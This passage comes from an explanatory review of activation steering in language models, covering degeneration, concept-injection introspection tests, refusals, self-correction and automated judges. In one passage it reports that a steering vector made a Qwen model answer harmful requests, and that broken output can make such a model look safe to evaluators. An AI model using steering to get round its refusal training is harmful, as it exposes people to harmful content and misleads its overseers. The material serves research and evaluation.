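Repairing activations with the diffusion model has also worked better than steering away from degeneration. When Wei and colleagues pushed activations along one direction towards clean text, their classifier classified the result as clean, but the text got worse. Evidently a single direction can't describe the usual range of activations, and the diffusion model can adjust all of an activation's dimensions together.

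Steering can move activations outside their natural range even when it isn't too strong. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut through the empty middle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to real activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones.

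### Do basins explain broken output?

Basins are a good explanation for sudden changes between two fluent outcomes, such as answering and refusing, or English and Chinese. They could also explain why the right steering strength depends on the prompt, since activations from different prompts start at different distances from a barrier.

Adding a random vector may do less damage because it rarely carries an activation across a barrier between stable regions. Finlayson and colleagues found that layers spread points apart most at about 90 degrees from a natural activation. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation always turns it by less than 90 degrees, however long the vector is. Along concept directions, a second stable region can be much closer.

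Text breaks down at roughly the angles we would expect from the plateau experiments. Louapre's threshold of 7 to 9, on activations of length 15, corresponds to a turn of about 25 to 31 degrees. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, an activation that started at right angles to the steering vector had turned by 30 degrees when perplexity reached eight times its normal level. Both results are somewhat below the 40 degrees at which GPT-2 began to react to random directions. But the agreement may be partly coincidence, because the GPT-2 test disturbed only one token and the other experiments steered many.

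Xu and colleagues assume that reliability declines gradually, which would explain the same damage without sharp borders. Average scores can't easily distinguish between the two views, because if every prompt failed abruptly but at different strengths between 6 and 10, the average would still decline gradually. Louapre observed that some prompts gave good answers while others failed completely at the same strength. This fits sharp borders better, although steep but smooth declines could look much the same.

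The basin account is weakest as an explanation of loops and broken grammar. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering fails when it stops short of a basin or goes past it, but they score only the next token in their language test. A Chinese token counts as a success even if it starts an endless loop. The claim that overshooting causes collapse is therefore an inference.

Over-steering is also a problem for their broader hypothesis that the layers make a coherent continuation almost certain whatever the input. Louapre's Llama produced "E E E E E" even though the added vector was shorter than the activation. Perhaps steering at every token adds errors faster than the layers can correct them. Or the activations may settle in a basin that leads to repetition.

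Applying the circle test to the tokens just before Louapre's model starts to loop could help distinguish these possibilities. If the activations lie on barriers, failed correction is the more likely cause. If they lie well inside a basin, the layers are moving them towards the broken output.

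## Refusals, off-topic answers and self-corrections

A steered model can write fluent sentences and still not answer the question. It may refuse, talk about something else, or break off and start again. Concept injection experiments have produced all three, because researchers ask the model about the steering itself. They add the vector for a concept such as "dust" and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought.

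Lindsey (2025) introduced this test at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and ran it on a range of Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Steering began just before the question and continued throughout the reply.

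A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before the concept word appeared. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect one, so lucky guesses can't explain the successes.

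The best layer was about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. When steering was weaker, the model usually reported nothing unusual. Lindsey also lists several other ways in which replies went wrong:

| What went wrong | Injected word | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| The model denied noticing anything, but the concept slipped in | ocean | "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." |
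| It described the concept as if it could see it | dust | "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" |
| It lost track of what it was | vegetables | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" |
| It ignored the question | poetry | "I find poetry as a living breath" |

The last three replies came from steering that was too strong. Like Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge, they are grammatical but are about the steered concept instead of the question. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

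Random vectors were harder for Opus 4.1 to detect than concept vectors. It detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 out of 100. At strength 4, it detected reversed concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones. For both random and reversed vectors, the words the model named followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a way of detecting activations that are unusual for the context, at least along some directions.

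### Sorting 88,000 replies from open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts. With 15 layers and 5 strengths, this made 61,575 trials for Qwen, and with 8 layers and 4 strengths, 26,272 for Llama. A smaller Claude model sorted the replies into five classes:

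| Class | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Coherent | Answers sensibly, whether the answer is yes or no |
| Denying | Claims to have no thoughts or no ability to introspect |
| Garbled | Repeats itself excessively or breaks down |
| Off-topic | Doesn't answer the question |
| Hallucinating | Mentions things or scenes that the question doesn't contain |

A plain "No injected thought detected" counts as coherent. The denying class is for replies that reject the whole idea of the test.

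Lederman and Mahowald plot the share of usable replies, which includes both coherent replies and denials. This share fell in both Qwen and Llama as steering strength rose. Qwen's replies were mostly usable at low and moderate strengths in early and middle layers. The share dipped sharply around layers 65 to 75, and it collapsed in the last layers and at the highest strength. Llama's dip came around layers 50 to 60, and almost none of its replies were usable at a strength of 11. Srivastav had likewise found that strong steering did the most damage in later layers.

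The detection rates leave out garbled, off-topic and hallucinating replies. This makes sense, since gibberish doesn't show whether a model noticed anything, but leaving them out can make a rate look more impressive than it is. Suppose only 10% of the 821 replies at some setting are usable and half of those claim a detection. The reported rate would be 50%, but only 41 replies, or 5% of the total, would have claimed a detection. The team kept steering strengths for Llama at which as few as 5% of replies were usable in the worst layer.

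| Averaged over strengths | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Claims a detection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Names the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Names the right concept, worst layer | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Without steering, neither model produced a false detection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but so few trials could easily miss a false-positive rate of a few percent.

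Both models claimed to detect something far more often than they could name it. The most common wrong guess for both was "apple", which made up 3,542 (75%) of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. "Dog" also ranked high in both models. Excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected.

Qwen may guess "apple" under steering partly because "apple" is its default word. When asked to name a word without steering, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% and still guessed it more than any other word under steering, so default words can't be the full explanation.

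Two further results suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate processes. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When steering stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed detections about as often as before, but for later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Presumably the model first detects that something is unusual, and continued steering then pushes the right word into the reply, much as steering pushed the bridge into Golden Gate Claude's recipes.

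### Does steering simply make a model say yes?

Injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to anything, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this test with 20 questions and 750 steered trials per question. Among the questions that each model answered with no when unsteered, all but one got yes answers in less than 3% of steered trials. The exception for Llama was whether snakes have eyelids (11%). For Qwen, it was whether the model had a special interest in fruits (23%), which may have the same cause as its mentions of apples.

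The objection is stronger when the question resembles the injection prompt. The researchers told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, and would do so on half the trials. When steered at layer 30 with a strength of 6, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. They also asked, in the same format, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always said no without steering, but said yes in 16% of coherent replies with steering.

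They also showed the models a transcript of another model taking the test and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, the steered models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves. The steered models had no information about the other model's activations, so a yes at those layers is no evidence that a model has detected its own steering.

At some earlier layers, Qwen claimed detections much more often for itself than for another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They then found that a long transcript about Qwen itself lowered its detection rate about as much as a transcript about another model. The prompt's length, rather than its subject, may therefore have caused much of the gap.

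The objection is therefore partly right. Steering makes a model more willing to accept strange claims when the prompt is about strange interventions, though it doesn't produce a general habit of saying yes. The rates in the table above overstate the model's sensitivity to the injection, but some of that sensitivity is probably real, because at the layers where the control rates were lowest, the detection rate was still higher than in any of the controls.

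### Three causes of an apparent refusal

Steering sometimes produces a refusal because the vector is related to refusing. In an earlier example, a single push into the refusal basin made a Llama model decline to explain why the sky is blue. This can also happen by accident when researchers pick features at random. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* excluded abstract features from its experiments, and gives as an example one labeled "The assistant should reject the user's request diplomatically". A model steered with that feature might politely decline to explain how to tie shoes. The reply would be useless, but it wouldn't be a sign that the model had broken down, because the vector represents polite refusal.

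A second cause is that models learn in training to deny having thoughts. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in tests of introspection. Anthropic also trained versions of some models to avoid refusals. These versions of Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku detected injections well above their false-alarm rate, but those of other models often reported injections when there were none. Models without any chat training also had many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. So the training that makes a model deny having thoughts may also help make its rare yes answers reliable.

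Lederman and Mahowald found signs of such a denial inside the models. They computed output scores from the activations at each layer to track the balance between "yes" and "no". In trials where the model answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often more than ten times as high as without steering, then fell in the late layers. On the unrelated plain questions, steering lowered these odds instead.

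*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also concludes that models are better at detecting steering than ordinary prompts reveal. It cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light training taught models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The trained models also named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training.

In the third kind, the model produces almost nothing, so it isn't really a refusal. In one experiment in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a heavily steered Qwen model's reply began with a line-break tag and went straight to end-of-text markers. At a lower strength, the reply to the same request began with one meaningless marker repeated four times. Cao and colleagues warn against reading such outputs as explicit refusals. The near-empty reply looks like an extreme case of truncation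 collapse, and software that strips out special markers would show it as a blank.

Simple comparisons can separate learned denials, refusals caused by the steering vector, and near-empty replies. A learned denial should also appear without steering. A refusal caused by the vector should be fluent and should disappear when another vector of the same length replaces it. For a near-empty reply, researchers need to look at the raw tokens, including the end marker.

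### Starting again while still steered

Models sometimes correct themselves after steering takes them off topic. In one of Lindsey's trials, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and stopped itself with "wait, that's odd". It then reported the injected thought correctly. This happened mostly when Lindsey steered late layers.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studies this behaviour in ordinary tasks and calls it Endogenous Steering Resistance. The researchers gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 how-to requests and steered every generated token with an unrelated feature. A language model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged about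 30.

In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, losing marks for an out-of-place reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering evidently still had an effect.

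Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. The new attempt was better in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all replies, and this 3.8% is the paper's measure of resistance. The researchers ran several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| No steering, all models | No restarts in 7,892 replies |
| Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of features | 3.6% successful restarts in 278 replies |
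| 20 new requests on other subjects | 5.0% successful restarts |
| Four other language models as judges | All ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest |

These results show that steering causes the restarts, and that the restarts don't depend on sparse-autoencoder features, the original requests or a single judge. The Wikipedia result is the least precise, because 3.6% of 278 is only 10 replies.

Another control tested whether the model has to detect the steering to correct itself. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted on 2% to 3% of the same requests and improved the answer about half the time. Overall, restarts improved about 7% to 13% of replies without steering and 1% to 1.5% with it.

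The model can therefore restart just by reading its own off-topic text, without detecting anything unusual in its activations. Steering makes both the restart and the recovery less likely. Lindsey's test excludes corrections based on reading the text by requiring the model to report the injection before writing the word. By that standard, most self-corrections wouldn't count as introspection.

The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. Placing on-topic text before a steered continuation produced about half of the improvement seen after a real correction. The other half might come from the correction's wording, which may guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text, or from internal processes that the correction triggers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

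Restarts were also limited to a narrow range of strengths. In a separate sweep, they were most common just below the strength that lowered first attempts' scores to 30 points. Weaker steering left little to correct, while stronger steering made the output repetitive and the model recovered less often.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Llama 3.1 8B also restarted more often after training on examples of self-correction, and again each restart was no more likely to succeed. Neither method seems to have made the models better at resisting the steering vector.

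### Do larger models resist steering?

The four smaller models in the self-correction study, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered through explicit restarts in fewer than 1% of replies. This is weak evidence that larger models resist steering better, because only one model restarted at a substantial rate, and the researchers can't separate the effect of its size from that of its architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B did little better than the 2B version, so the rate didn't rise steadily with size. Counting explicit restarts also misses models that return to the subject without announcing it.

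The researchers also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through the model, compared with about 60% for three of the smaller models. They chose that layer partly because it gave clearer results, and suggest that earlier steering leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. Some of the apparent effect of model size may therefore come from the choice of layer.

The experiment also can't show whether large models need stronger steering to go off topic in the first place, because the researchers adjusted the strength until every model's first attempts were about equally poor. Other studies suggest that large models may. The paper cites Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that Contrastive Activation Addition became less effective as Llama 2 models got larger. Summarising experiments by Braun and colleagues suggest the same, though the relative steering strength may have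 differed between models.

Size doesn't protect a model from breakdown, however. With Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in these experiments, fewer than a quarter of usable replies contained a claim to have detected an injection at strengths of 3 to 6, even at the best layer. At a strength of 11, nearly all replies were unusable. The useful range of strengths was therefore narrow, at least for this task.

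Size also didn't clearly predict which models detected the injection. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, did best, but capability wasn't strongly linked to success among the other Claude models. Overall, the evidence somewhat supports the idea that larger models tolerate more steering, but it doesn't show that larger models become incoherent before steering can change what they write about, or that they generally correct themselves.

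### When automated judges misread broken text

Most of these results depend on a language model that sorts or scores the replies, and broken text can mislead it in several ways.

A judge may count gibberish as successful steering towards hallucination (making things up), since nonsense is also untrue. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, where they steered three models towards behaviours such as flattery and hallucination. They therefore scored fluency separately, and used a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 replies were at least partly fluent. In most combinations, either very few replies were broken or a large majority were, so the exact cut-off made little difference. This split also fits the abrupt onset of collapse in earlier experiments.

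In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) read the replies themselves and found that the two versions of their method with the highest automatic scores often produced degenerate text.

Broken text can also make a steered model look safe. Cao and colleagues used a vector that makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. Out of 313 requests, there were 117 such answers at a strength of 2.5, 40 at a strength of 3 and none at a strength of 5. Only 63 answers were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5, so the falling counts don't show that the model had begun to refuse again. Of the 63 coherent answers at a strength of 3, 40 (63%) were harmful.

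The self-correction researchers found a similar error when they tried to measure silent recovery. They had a judge rate from 0 to 10 how far each reply returned to the subject, and compared 40 of its ratings with those of a person who hadn't seen them. The person gave an average of only 3.3 to replies that the judge rated 8 or higher. The judge had given high ratings to some replies written entirely in another language, apparently mistaking them for an orderly recovery. It also gave credit for recovery to replies that had never left the subject. The researchers didn't use this judge for any of their main results.

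Sometimes a judge gives no score. When Wei and colleagues steered their storm story most strongly, the judge declined to rate any of the continuations at some settings, which their chart marks as unrated. Leaving unrated replies out of an average would make strong steering look better than it was. If a judge gives six replies 4 out of 5 and declines to rate four broken ones, the average is 4, but counting the broken ones as 1 lowers it to 2.8.

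A judge with more specific instructions may avoid some of these errors. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) tells its judge to compare each steered reply with the original text and ignore tone. The judge must give the lowest score to loops, gibberish, sudden changes of language or script, and replies that make no sense in context. This should stop broken text from passing as a success, but a single score can't show which of these failures occurred. To show that, researchers need separate classes like those of Lederman and Mahowald, plus one for changes of language and one for nearly empty replies.
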